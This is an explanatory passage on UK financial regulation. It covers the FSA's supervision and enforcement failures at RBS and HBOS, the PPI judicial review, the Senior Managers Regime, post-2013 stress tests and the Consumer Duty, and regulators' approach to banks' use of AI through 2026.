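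Meanwhile, the FSA went ahead with its 2007 ARROW assessment of RBS. In April the planning panel decided that risk management was not a high priority for the assessment. On 25 October, just after the takeover, the FSA sent RBS's board a letter that specifically excluded the risks of buying ABN AMRO, which it planned to assess in the second half of 2008. The attached programme had 16 items, down from 42 in 2005, because supervisors felt more able to rely on RBS's own controls.

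The FSA put RBS on its internal watchlist in November 2007 and in the following spring pressed it to raise capital. After RBS announced a £12bn share issue in April 2008, supervisors shifted their attention to Barclays and to smaller lenders that looked weaker. The FSA made no contingency plans for RBS's failure.

### HBOS

Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS. Unlike RBS, it did little complicated trading. In the foreword to the 2015 report, Andrew Bailey, then head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, described it as "a simple bank that nonetheless managed to create a big problem". It lent too much, a large share of it to companies and against commercial property, and depended on markets for its funding. On 1 October 2008 it asked the Bank of England for emergency lending because it would soon be unable to pay its debts. The Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential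 Regulation Authority attributed its loss of funding largely to worries about its solvency.

Supervisors had described these dangers to HBOS in an interim ARROW letter in January 2004. They told the bank that its ambitious growth put it out of line with its peers. They wanted proper controls over its fast-growing commercial property lending, a detailed plan for stable and varied funding, and a fallback in case funding became difficult. The 2015 report calls this a reasonable and early account of the risks that eventually materialised.

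The FSA then used one of its stronger powers, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, which allowed it to commission a report on a firm from an outside expert, known as a skilled person. In 2004 the accountancy firm PwC carried out such a review of how HBOS managed risk. The firm under review usually nominated the expert, subject to the FSA's approval, which made the expert less independent. The FSA rarely commissioned these reports, because both it and the firms tended to see them as a first step towards punishment. It commissioned 17 to 19 a year across all the firms it regulated between 2004/05 and 2006/07, compared with 88 in 2009/10.

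In December 2004, Paul Moore, the former head of regulatory risk at HBOS, complained to the FSA, alleging that the bank had made inappropriate changes to his department that year. He also accused the chief executive, James Crosby, of breaking the bank's personnel policies when Crosby made him redundant and appointed a new group risk director. The FSA relied on departments like Moore's to find problems, so a claim that HBOS had weakened one should have concerned it a great deal.

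Supervisors passed the allegations to senior managers at the FSA. The accountancy firm KPMG investigated in 2005, though not under the FSA's formal powers. KPMG and the FSA both concluded that the changes at HBOS were appropriate. Crosby denied the allegations. He had joined the FSA's board in January 2004, while running HBOS, and resigned from it in February 2009 when the allegations became a public controversy.

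The Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority found no evidence that Crosby had used his seat on the FSA's board to influence the supervision of HBOS. The board did not make decisions about individual firms. The two regulators thought his position might have made him more open with supervisors. He tended to contact the manager of the HBOS team directly, while the heads of other large firms usually spoke to more senior people, and this helped give HBOS a reputation for cooperation. The regulators accepted that the FSA might have been more lenient as a result, but found no evidence that it was.

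The FSA resisted pressure from HBOS at least once. In June 2007 HBOS's chairman protested to McCarthy because the FSA would not yet approve the bank's capital models. The FSA reviewed its decision and upheld it, then gave conditional approval in September after HBOS had done more work.

Moore's complaint is weak evidence that the FSA ignored a correct prediction of HBOS's collapse, because it concerned a department and his dismissal, and investigators did not uphold it. In its defence, the FSA said in 2009 that it had been concerned about risk management at HBOS since well before Moore's allegations. If so, supervisors did not need a whistleblower to alert them to the problem, and it is unclear why they achieved so little afterwards.

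The FSA repeatedly postponed its reviews of HBOS. It completed a full ARROW assessment in December 2004 and planned the next for December 2006, with an interim review at the end of 2005. It postponed the interim review by six months for lack of staff, then put off the full one until late 2007 because it would have been odd to do both within six months. After a further delay when HBOS's share price collapsed in March 2008, it sent the final letter on 22 April, three years and four months after the previous full letter. The interim review involved no detailed investigation, so supervisors never properly reconsidered their priorities in the years when doing so might have made a difference.

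The HBOS team also lacked experience, continuity and support from above. Clive Briault, the managing director responsible for supervising retail banks, did not meet HBOS's board during the period the 2015 report covers. Tiner, the chief executive until July 2007, said it was his "absolute expectation" that a managing director would have relationships with such boards. Briault seems not to have known of this expectation, and he and the director below him both said it matched neither the FSA's framework nor its practice. The minutes of the FSA's executive committee mention HBOS only once before August 2007, to record that the bank was unhappy about the decision on its models.

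Senior people did give supervisors one clear message, which was to avoid becoming "shadow directors", outsiders who in effect run a company without being on its board. Tiner recalled colleagues warning him about it almost every day. The concern was reasonable, since a regulator that makes a bank's decisions will find it hard to blame the bank for the results. But the FSA's version of the warning also discouraged supervisors from analysing a bank's strategy and saying that it was dangerous, which they can do without taking over.

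### Failed execution and failed design

The 2011 report found that supervisors had generally followed the FSA's approach at RBS, unlike at Northern Rock, but that the approach itself was flawed. The one material exception was that supervisors never definitively established how much capital RBS had at the end of March 2008.

If the FSA's approach was sound and one team neglected it, the FSA needed to train its staff, check their work and make them keep records. It reached roughly this conclusion in March 2008. RBS is strong evidence that those measures would not have been enough. If Northern Rock's supervisors had worked to the normal standard, they would have met the bank more often and set it a risk mitigation programme. They would probably still have let its board decide whether to depend on short-term funding, as their colleagues did at RBS.

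The FSA's design also contributed to some of the failures that the auditors blamed on Northern Rock's supervisors. The auditors criticised the team for not pressing the bank about its business model, but the FSA had never made questioning a firm's overall strategy part of a supervisor's job. It also hadn't required the financial analysis that might have alerted the panel. The missing records and the year without meetings are much better examples of failed execution.

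The verdict on RBS has the opposite weakness, because an approach that requires little is easy to comply with. The FSA had no procedure for large takeovers that supervisors could break. They could also accept an assurance about liquidity without violating any standard, because the approach was to rely on managers. The report also questioned several individual judgments, such as accepting the chief executive's edits and ignoring the guidance on foreign currencies. A stricter reviewer might have called some of these failures of execution too.

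At HBOS, the late reviews and the confusion over Briault's role look like poor execution, but other problems were part of the FSA's approach. The FSA did not require supervisors to write down a strategy for each bank, and its executive committee never considered how far supervisors were relying on banks' managers or set a limit on that reliance.

The 2015 report by the Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority called the FSA's high-level approach, which it described as risk-based and principles-based, "sound" but "poorly executed". The 2011 report had judged the overall philosophy flawed. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as part of the philosophy. The 2015 report separates the general ideas from the decisions to staff supervision thinly, rely on banks' managers and reward cooperative firms with less scrutiny, while the 2011 report treats them all as one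 philosophy. Both hold the FSA's senior management responsible for those decisions, and the 2015 report says that senior management "designed (or failed to redesign) a deficient approach".

After January 2004, the FSA's supervisors failed to make HBOS change course, even though they had identified the main dangers and told the bank about them, which was what ARROW was designed for. To succeed while the bank's profits were rising, they would have needed more experienced people and the active support of the FSA's leaders, both of which they lacked, according to the 2015 report.

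## Punishing a breach of a broad principle

A regulator that has failed to stop a bank taking dangerous risks can still punish the people who took them, which may make their successors more careful, but it first has to prove a breach. The police can use a camera reading to prove that a driver exceeded 70 miles an hour, but a regulator that accuses a board of failing to act with due skill and care has to win an argument about what a competent board would have done. The FSA decided it could not win that argument against the directors of RBS, though it relied on equally broad wording in a dispute over payment protection insurance and won.

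### The decision not to act against RBS's directors

The FSA's enforcement lawyers began investigating RBS in March 2009 with help from the accountancy firm PwC. The investigation covered losses in the investment bank, the purchase of ABN AMRO and the documents RBS had issued to investors. According to the FSA's report, it involved more than 50 interviews and a review of over 20,000 documents. In December 2010 the FSA announced that it would take no action. It said it had found a series of bad decisions, but no fraud or dishonesty by senior people and no failure of governance by the board.

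One executive, Johnny Cameron, the chairman of RBS's investment bank, agreed in May 2010 not to take another full-time job in financial services or a position of significant influence at a regulated firm. In return, the FSA dropped disciplinary action against him. It did not find that he had broken its requirements, and he made no admission.

To fine or publicly censure a director, the FSA had to prove that the director had personally breached its Statements of Principle for Approved Persons, a set of broad standards for individuals, or had knowingly taken part in a breach by the bank. Both grounds required evidence of personal fault, and having run a bank that failed was not enough, as it would have been under strict liability. The FSA could punish a bad commercial judgment only if it showed that the way the directors reached it was clearly deficient, or that no reasonable person could have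 made it with the information available at the time.

The ABN AMRO bid looked like the best candidate. A bidder normally carries out due diligence, an examination of the target's accounts, contracts and risks. RBS sent ABN AMRO a detailed request for information on 26 April 2007, and three days later received the two folders and a CD. RBS's risk staff had wanted to check the quality and valuation of ABN AMRO's complex credit investments, but could not do so properly with this material. On 3 May executives told the board that they had found nothing to rule out a bid. Some directors joined that meeting by telephone and could not see all the slides. RBS and its partners later offered €71.1bn, in what was then the largest bank takeover in the world.

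The FSA's lawyers thought these checks were inadequate for such a large and complicated purchase, but also thought a case would have minimal chance of success. No rule, code or professional standard specified how much due diligence was enough. Targets of contested bids usually disclose very little, and RBS had done about as much as other bidders did. It had also warned investors in the offer document that its review was limited and that it might inherit unknown liabilities. The FSA would have had to persuade an independent tribunal that RBS had acted unreasonably even though it had followed common practice and disclosed the limits of its review.

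Cameron told investigators that RBS had bought NatWest in 2000 without due diligence, because that bid was hostile too, and that nearly all the surprises afterwards had been pleasant. He thought this had made the bank complacent. The lawyers also doubted that better information would have changed the decision, since RBS owned similar investments and was not worried about them. That is a weaker point, because the missing checks look less important only if one accepts that RBS had also misjudged its own risks.

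Comparisons with other banks repeatedly weakened the FSA's cases. Its lawyers considered a case against Fred Goodwin, RBS's chief executive, for putting Cameron in charge of the investment bank when his background was in lending rather than trading. They decided the appointment was reasonable, partly because other banks divided the leadership of their investment banks similarly, and partly because banks run by experienced traders had also lost heavily. If "reasonable" means roughly what competitors were doing, a whole industry can make the same mistake without anyone breaking the principle.

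A precise rule might have made a breach easier to prove. But a rule listing the documents a bank must inspect before a takeover would have effectively banned hostile bids, because the target would refuse to hand them over. Turner instead recommended requiring the regulator's approval for major bank acquisitions, so that the argument about risk would take place before the purchase.

Breaking a precise rule did not always lead to punishment either. RBS broke one when its sterling liquidity ratio stayed below the minimum for more than a year. The lawyers decided not to pursue this breach because the bank's overall liquidity had not suffered, RBS had reported the error itself and the FSA had already chosen to deal with it by other means. They also thought they might have been able to sustain a case over RBS's confusion about its capital in spring 2008, but decided it was only a breach of process.

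The vagueness of the standards was only part of the reason the FSA found it hard to punish RBS. Its supervisors had also accepted the bank's behaviour before the crisis. When the lawyers judged whether RBS's wider failings had been reasonable, they took into account how the FSA had approached the same matters, and wrote that applying standards retrospectively would "raise serious issues of unfairness".

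### The HBOS case

In September 2012 the FSA fined Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending at the bank HBOS, £500,000 and banned him from senior positions in finance. It found that he had breached a very broad standard by failing to manage his division with due skill, care and diligence.

So a regulator could use a broad principle against a banker for imprudent lending. Cummings had managed one division for several years, and the FSA could point to the division's weak controls as well as its bad loans. By contrast, the RBS directors who bid for ABN AMRO had decided together, on advice, and had followed the expected procedure. A principle about skill and care seems easier to enforce against poor management of a business than against a single disastrous choice.

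### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance covers a borrower's loan repayments if, for example, the borrower cannot work. Banks often sold it for a single premium, which they added to the loan and charged interest on. Suppose someone borrows £5,000 for five years and the bank adds a £1,000 premium. If the borrower repays everything after one year, four-fifths of the cover is unused, and a proportionate refund would be £800. Many policies gave a smaller refund, and customers often did not know this.

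Other customers did not realise that the insurance was optional, or bought policies under which they could never claim. In the year to March 2009, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints against financial firms, upheld 89% of the complaints it decided about this insurance. Its chairman had told the FSA in a July 2008 letter that individual complaints were the wrong way to deal with a systemic problem, because most of the people entitled to compensation had never complained.

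In August 2010 the FSA published a package of measures on how firms should handle these complaints. The package listed common failings in past sales and linked them to the FSA's Principles and detailed rules. If a sale had a substantial flaw, such as the seller pressuring the customer or not disclosing an important exclusion, the firm should assume, unless there was evidence to the contrary, that the customer would not have bought the policy. Firms also had to consider customers who had not complained.

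The British Bankers' Association asked the High Court to declare the package unlawful. In *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*, Ouseley (2011) set out the banks' case in detail before rejecting it.

One of their arguments was that because customers could not sue over a breach of a Principle, a breach should not lead to compensation by another route. The judge replied that this restriction only kept claims out of court. The Ombudsman had a legal duty to decide what was "fair and reasonable", and would fail in that duty if it ignored the Principles.

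The banks' more important argument was that the FSA had already written detailed rules on selling insurance, and that if those rules put the Principles into practice, a bank that had followed them had done everything required of it. Bank staff had trained on the rules and designed their sales procedures around them. For example, the rules required a written summary of the policy, and the salesperson had to tell the customer that it was important to read it. The FSA was now treating it as a common failing if the salesperson had not also drawn attention to the terms for refunds on early repayment during the conversation.

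The FSA answered with examples of sales that no specific rule prohibited. A bank could sell a policy to someone it knew could never claim or, if it gave no advice, sell a policy that cost more than the most it could pay out. The FSA's witness accepted that such sales might break one of the detailed rules on particular facts, but said they would breach the Principles in any case. The banks replied that the Principle on integrity would deal with the worst abuses. Ouseley saw little point in stretching that Principle to cover conduct that the Principles on fairness and clear information already covered.

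He described the Principles as "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added". They always applied, even when a firm had kept the detailed rules. The FSA accepted that it could not use a Principle to contradict a rule, for instance by requiring something the rule forbade. But it could use one to require more than the rule did. The rules barely covered how a salesperson should describe a policy aloud, so the Principles could require a balanced account of its drawbacks.

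Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) reported that the banks lost on every ground. They gave up the following month, according to New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011).

At the time of the judgment, Fountain Court put the estimated cost of the FSA's measures at between £1.1bn and £3.2bn. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation* shows that firms paid £38.3bn between January 2011 and December 2019, about twelve times the top of that range. Customers made more than 32.4 million complaints, according to the FCA's final report on the August 2019 deadline for claims.

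The Principles do not account for all of this money, since many sales had also broken detailed rules. The Ombudsman's barrister told the court that the Principles made very little practical difference to complaints, because the detailed rules repeated the important Principles, and the judge thought he might well be right. But the Principles clearly removed a defence. After the judgment, a bank could no longer answer a complaint merely by showing that it had supplied the right documents.

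The remedy also came late. The Principles had applied to these sales since January 2005, when the FSA took over regulating insurance sales, but the legal dispute ended more than six years later. For most of that time the FSA was running Treating Customers Fairly, its showcase programme for this Principle. The programme did not prevent one of the largest mis-selling scandals in UK history, although the Principle helped customers get their money back.

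Much of the difference between the FSA's success here and its retreat over RBS came from what it was asking for. Here it wanted firms to compensate customers, so it did not need to prove that a particular executive was at fault. It could also use tens of thousands of similar complaints to work out what usually went wrong, whereas the RBS case concerned a single €71bn takeover. The defence that everyone else was doing the same thing helped RBS's directors, but it did not help the banks here at all.

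### Standards that become clear afterwards

The banks had a serious complaint about fairness. In 2010 the FSA published a list of failings that affected how firms should judge sales going back to 2005. If the regulator had wanted salespeople to explain refund terms aloud, it could have consulted on a rule at the start.

Ouseley thought that little had changed except the emphasis, because the FSA's Handbook had always said that the Principles could require more than the detailed rules. This is a good legal answer, but a firm may know that a principle applies and still not know what it requires. In 2006 the industry and the FSA had agreed that the policy summary should illustrate the effect of a disproportionately small refund. The banks showed Ouseley a later decision in which a firm had followed that agreement and still lost before the Ombudsman. They also showed him a 2006 decision in which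 the Ombudsman had found for the firm because the documents disclosed the refund terms.

The objection is strong in a case like that, but weak where a bank knowingly sold insurance to a customer who could never claim, since nobody needs a rule to see that this is unfair. The objection is also stronger when the regulator bans a director, who loses a career, than when a bank has to refund, with interest, a premium it arguably should not have taken.

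Julia Black described the fear behind this objection in her 2010 paper. Critics say principles-based regulation lets regulators "put the boot in retrospectively" once they decide they dislike a firm's conduct. Black calls the underlying problem interpretive risk, the chance that a firm will read a principle one way and the regulator or a court will later read it another. A regulator can make misreadings less likely by issuing guidance, and can make their consequences less severe, for example by accepting as a defence that the firm took proper care. She warned that punishing every small misjudgment will drive firms back to detailed rules.

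The FSA made almost the opposite threat to the banks. In a response reproduced in the judgment, it warned that stepping back from the Principles would force it to write more prescriptive rules, leaving firms less flexibility. Both claims can be true, since a regulator that cannot enforce principles at all will need detailed rules as well.

Her warning was about small misjudgments, so the payment protection case, which involved widespread mis-selling, is weak evidence against her view. It does suggest that a regulator can impose very large costs under a broad principle if the conduct is bad enough and the failings are easy to describe.

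### The Senior Managers Regime

Turner wanted to change the law for bankers who endanger their own bank. In his foreword to the Financial Services Authority's report on RBS, he suggested strict liability for directors, or automatic consequences that would not require the regulator to prove fault. Directors of a failed bank might lose deferred pay, or be banned from senior jobs in finance unless they could show that they had tried to prevent the failure. He accepted that strict liability might cause injustice and discourage good people from working in banks.

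Parliament chose a milder remedy, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has tied responsibilities to named people since 2016. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that a firm has needed a regulator's approval before appointing anyone to a senior management role, and that each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities setting out what they are in charge of. For staff below that level who could do significant harm, the firm itself must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. Conduct rules set basic standards of behaviour.

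This makes it harder for an executive to say that a problem was somebody else's job. It might have helped the FSA find out who should have noticed the error in RBS's liquidity returns. It would have done much less about ABN AMRO, where the FSA already knew who was responsible because the whole board had voted for the bid. The FSA lacked a standard that the directors had clearly failed to meet.

The original legislation, passed in 2013, went further and reversed the burden of proof. If a bank broke a requirement, the senior manager responsible for that part of the business would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government dropped this before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps, which makes cases harder to win. Even the tougher version might not have led to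 a finding against RBS's directors, because it applied only once the regulator had shown that the bank itself had broken a requirement, and the FSA did not think it could show that about the due diligence.

The best-known penalties under the regime have had little to do with the risks that ruined RBS. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over his oversight of a supplier before a botched move to a new computer system. Both cases show that the regulators can punish senior people for breaching broadly worded standards. The small number of cases may mean that the regime deters misconduct, but no British bank the size of RBS or HBOS has failed since 2016, so nobody knows how the regime would work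 against a board that had taken too much risk.

Ministers now want to loosen the regime. In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators consulted on changes, aiming to halve the burden on firms. Most of the changes that the regulators could make without new legislation took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). They include simpler requirements for criminal record checks and statements of responsibilities.

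The larger changes need an Act of Parliament. HM Treasury plans to remove the certification requirements and the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities from the legislation, and let the regulators decide what to put in their rulebooks. Large firms had complained of having to do thousands of individual assessments every year, and several respondents thought the certificates had become a formality. For some senior roles, a firm would assess a candidate and notify the regulator without waiting for approval. A minority of respondents feared that this would remove an objective check and that a firm might appoint someone unsuitable under pressure from its group headquarters.

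The government introduced the changes in the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which had its first reading in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). In Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, Lord Sikka objects that the Bill dismantles reforms made after the 2008 crash. Lord Altrincham, a former director of the Co-operative Bank, supports it in the same debate because he sees a huge need to reduce the regime's bureaucracy. The Lords finished examining the Bill in committee on 8 July (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

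Cutting paperwork need not weaken accountability, because managers a firm appoints by notification would have the same duties as other managers. It is riskier to let firms make the first judgment about whether some of their own senior managers are fit for the job. Before the crisis, the FSA left a similar judgment about competence to the banks.

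## What replaced the approach after 2009

In March 2008 the FSA's board reaffirmed its approach, which it called "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation". In a speech on 12 March 2009, Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". He kept the term "outcomes-focused" but dropped "more principles-based".

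The rest of Sants's argument was more careful, as shown by the long extracts in *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change*, a client note from the law firm Katten. Sants said the FSA had always described itself as evidence-based, risk-based and principles-based. It would keep the first two labels, but he thought people had misunderstood the third. He said the FSA could never have worked on principles alone, because European law contained so many rules and because some areas, including prudential regulation, needed them. He still wanted to move away from prescriptive rules and to judge executives on the consequences of their decisions. He called "outcomes-focused regulation" "a better strapline" for this approach.

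The FSA kept the eleven Principles for Businesses in its Handbook when it changed its slogan, and seventeen months later it based its payment protection insurance measures on them.

The remark about people with no principles is also a poor explanation of the bank failures. The FSA's own investigation of RBS found no fraud or dishonesty by senior people, and a dishonest banker can evade an exact rule too.

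Sants's more important point was that supervisors would now "make judgments on the judgments of senior management" and step in if they thought a decision endangered the FSA's objectives. He called this a move from regulation "based only on observable facts to regulation based on judgments about the future". The new label fits this move awkwardly. A bank that expands quickly on short-term funding may report record profits and few defaults for five years, so a supervisor who judges it by its results has no reason to object until those results worsen, and by then the bank may have failed. To object earlier, the supervisor has to predict trouble and be willing to act on that prediction.

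He also promised tougher enforcement and said that people "should be very frightened of the FSA". The FSA's first criminal prosecution for insider dealing came to trial that week. These prosecutions were about market conduct, like the fines McCarthy had cited two years before.

### Intensive supervision

The FSA started to change its practice before it changed the name of its approach. It announced its Supervisory Enhancement Programme in March 2008, in the same press release that reported the board's continued support for principles. The programme set a minimum number of supervisors for each high-impact firm and created a group of specialists to check that supervisors were following procedure. The FSA also promised more attention to liquidity and more contact between its senior managers and the firms.

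At the time of his speech, Sants expected the FSA to have hired 280 extra supervisors and specialists by the end of 2009. He described this as a 30% increase in supervisory capacity, which implies that the FSA had a little over 900 such staff before. In the Turner Review, the FSA said that a major British bank would have 10 to 20 supervisors, and that the longest gap between full ARROW reviews of high-impact firms would fall from three years to two.

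Supervisors' work would also change. They would compare banks to find those with unusual strategies, ask whether a business model could last, and raise a bank's capital or liquidity requirements if they thought its strategy too risky. They would assess applicants for senior posts on technical skill as well as honesty, and examine how banks paid their staff.

Turner also wanted the FSA to look much harder at banks' accounts. When its staff examined balance sheets in detail during the rescues, they found that banks were putting significantly different values on similar trading assets. The FSA had not been closely monitoring these differences.

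Even so, he stopped well short of the American model, in which examiners work inside the bank and read individual loan files. He argued that the intensity of supervision did not explain which countries had escaped the crisis. Canada used few supervisors per bank and Spain used many, yet both had suffered less than Britain or the United States. Spain later needed European loans to rescue its savings banks in 2012. That weakens Turner's praise for Spanish regulation but, if anything, supports his point that having many examiners is not enough.

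### The regulators that took over in 2013

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) describes its supervision as forward-looking and based on judgment, much as Sants had promised. Its supervisors assess whether a bank is sound today and whether it would still be sound if conditions worsened. They place each firm in one of five stages according to how close they think it is to failure. As a firm moves up the stages, the PRA intervenes more and prepares for its collapse. Supervisors can therefore act against a bank that has not yet broken a numerical limit.

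The PRA kept broad principles. Since 2014 it has had eight Fundamental Rules, which are mostly principles despite their name. One requires a firm to maintain adequate financial resources at all times, which is almost the wording of the FSA's Principle 4. Another is very broad, requiring only that a firm act in a prudent manner.

The PRA tries to make sure that a bank can fail without severe disruption, and does not try to prevent every failure. The Banking Act 2009 gave the authorities a special procedure for failing banks, which they had lacked when Northern Rock collapsed.

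The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks across the whole financial system. Its members include the heads of the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and it can direct both regulators on certain matters. Parliament meant this arrangement to close the gap Turner had found between the Bank's work and the FSA's.

In 2014, for example, the committee recommended that each lender limit loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of its new mortgages. Turner had left open whether to have such a limit. The committee also sets a capital buffer that it can raise in a boom and cut in a recession. With a buffer of 2%, a bank with £100bn of relevant risk-weighted assets needs another £2bn of capital. MPs had wanted some tools to be automatic, but the committee still has to decide whether to use this one.

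### Stress tests with the regulator's scenario

Before the crisis, banks largely designed their own stress tests. Since 2014 the Bank of England has set a common scenario for the largest ones. Suppose a bank has £14bn of capital and £100bn of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 14%. In the scenario it loses £7bn on loans but earns £3bn from the rest of its business, so its capital falls to £10bn. Its surviving loans also become riskier, which raises risk-weighted assets to £110bn. Its ratio falls to 9.1%, so it passes if the Bank has set its threshold at 7%. A bank that falls below its threshold may have to raise capital or cut its lending plans.

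A bank allowed to choose its own scenario could assume losses of £3bn and report no fall in capital. RBS had done something similar when it assessed its capital needs at an unusually low confidence level.

The stress tests still rely partly on self-assessment. Each bank estimates its own losses using its own models, and the Bank of England then compares and adjusts the results. But because all the banks assume the same fall in house prices, a bank that reports much smaller losses than its competitors on similar mortgages will stand out.

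Some banks have failed the Bank of England's stress tests. The 2014 scenario included a 35% fall in house prices, and the hypothetical losses wiped out the Co-operative Bank's capital. RBS fell short in 2016 and had to produce a new plan. The 2025 scenario combined a 5% fall in national output with a 28% fall in house prices. The seven participating banks' combined capital ratio dropped from 14.5% to about 11%, and none had to raise more capital. That result is reassuring for that scenario, but the next crisis may look quite different. The Bank now runs the full test every two years instead of every year.

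### How banks have fared since

No major British bank has needed a government rescue since the FSA closed. The capital ratio at the start of the 2025 test was 14.5%, compared with an average of 5.7% for RBS's peers at the end of 2007, on a broadly similar definition of capital.

The pandemic of 2020 was the biggest shock in this period. The Financial Policy Committee cut its capital buffer to zero so that banks could keep lending, and the largest banks cancelled their dividends at the PRA's request. Northern Rock, by contrast, had announced a higher dividend weeks before it needed emergency support. But the government also paid the wages of millions of workers and guaranteed many business loans. Banks would have lost more without that help, so their survival is only limited evidence that the new regulation worked.

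In March 2023 the American lender Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The PRA had already required its British branch to become a separate company with its own capital, exercising a power Turner had wanted the FSA to use more readily. The Bank of England used the Banking Act procedure to sell that company to HSBC for £1. Depositors lost nothing and the rescue used no public money, but the company was small and had a willing buyer.

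Metro Bank, a medium-sized lender, is a less reassuring case. In January 2019 it revealed that it had applied the wrong risk weights to some of its commercial loans, and raised its risk-weighted assets by about £900m. The PRA later fined it £5.4m. The regulator had relied on the bank's own calculation, as it had with RBS's liquidity ratio.

The system-wide approach has also had failures. In September 2022 the price of British government bonds fell sharply, and pension funds that had borrowed to invest in them had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3bn of bonds to stop the cycle of falling prices and forced sales. The Financial Policy Committee had examined the risk from these funds in 2018, but the funds were still not prepared for a fall that large.

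### The Consumer Duty

Conduct regulation moved more openly back towards broad standards. On 31 July 2023 the FCA added a twelfth Principle, the Consumer Duty. In most dealings with ordinary customers, it replaces the older Principles on fairness and clear communication.

| | Treating Customers Fairly | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly | Act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers |
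| Legal form | An existing Principle, which the FSA developed through speeches and guidance | A new Principle with supporting rules, after formal consultation |
| Price | Not one of the six outcomes | The price must be reasonable for the benefits |
| Evidence | Each firm's own plan and monitoring | Monitoring of customers' results, with a board review at least once a year |

The supporting rules require firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, price, communication and customer support. This resembles the combination of principles and rules that Julia Black recommended in 2008. The consultation also addresses the old complaint that firms were "regulated by speeches".

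The requirement on price might have stopped much of the payment protection scandal, because a policy on which the customer can never claim is poor value at any price. A similar requirement has already had some effect. In early 2024 the FCA persuaded insurers to suspend sales of guaranteed asset protection insurance, which covers the gap between a written-off car's value and what the driver paid or still owes. Customers were getting back only 6% of their premiums in claims. The FCA acted before large numbers of complaints had built up. However, insurers had been subject to a separate rule on fair value since 2021, so the suspension cannot be attributed entirely to the Consumer Duty.

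Firms still make the first judgment about whether they comply, and customers still cannot sue over a breach of the Duty.

### Growth returns as an objective

The FSA only had to "have regard" to Britain's competitive position. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave both the PRA and the FCA a secondary objective of supporting the economy's international competitiveness and growth, which they may pursue only in ways compatible with their main objectives. This formally protects the safety of banks, but banks look safe in a long boom, and a regulator may then find it hard to explain why safety should prevent a measure expected to increase growth.

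Ministers have kept pressing for lighter regulation. In 2025 the government set a target of cutting the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter, and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, described regulation in too many areas as "a boot on the neck" of businesses. The FCA stopped expecting every board to have a Consumer Duty champion. In December 2025 the Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the banking system's tier 1 capital from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%.

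That reduction still leaves requirements far above those of 2007. A regulator that never removed a requirement would end up with many useless ones. The committee also published its reasons for the reduction.

### Banks' use of artificial intelligence

The regulators have relied on their existing framework to govern banks' use of AI. The PRA's 2023 principles on managing model risk apply whatever technology a model uses. The FCA has said for years that it will not write AI-specific rules, and relies instead on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime.

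MPs thought this too passive. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. It asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year and wanted stress tests designed for shocks caused by AI. It also urged the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", which would let regulators oversee the services those companies supply to the financial sector.

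Eight days later, three ministers wrote to the Bank of England asking for a plan to enable safe AI innovation and a yearly account of how regulation had helped AI-driven growth in finance.

On 1 April the Bank replied to both the committee's report and the ministers' letter, using much of the same text. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told the MPs that AI would be a topic of "exploration and scrutiny" in the PRA's discussions with firms, while Breeden and Woods (2026) told the ministers it would be a topic of "exploration". The difference may be accidental, but it shows how a regulator can present the same policy as caution to one audience and encouragement to another.

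All three bodies rejected the "wait and see" label (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, listed surveys, round tables and research as evidence of its work. Most of this was monitoring, which is compatible with the MPs' charge that the Bank was waiting. Her better argument for not intervening yet was that financial firms did not appear to be using the most advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system. She added that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps rapidly.

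She offered less on stress tests than the committee had asked for. The Bank would analyse AI scenarios and use them to inform its wider tests, and it was working with other countries on simulations of AI trading agents that might all sell at once. The Treasury had designated no critical third parties by December 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury expected to make its first decisions during 2026.

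The FCA's guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from its supervision and from trials in which firms test AI systems with its help. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says firms had struggled to apply the existing framework to new uses of AI. The lawyers advised firms to compare each of their AI uses with the FCA's examples and keep evidence that they meet its expectations. Compliance staff treated the FSA's speeches on fair treatment in much the same way, and the FCA's illustrative examples may again become unofficial rules.

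The old label has also returned. In July 2026 the FCA published a review of AI in consumer finance by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. In the announcement, FCA chair Ashley Alder praised the regulator's "principles-based, outcomes focussed approach" to AI, wording that again combined the two halves of the FSA's 2008 phrase.

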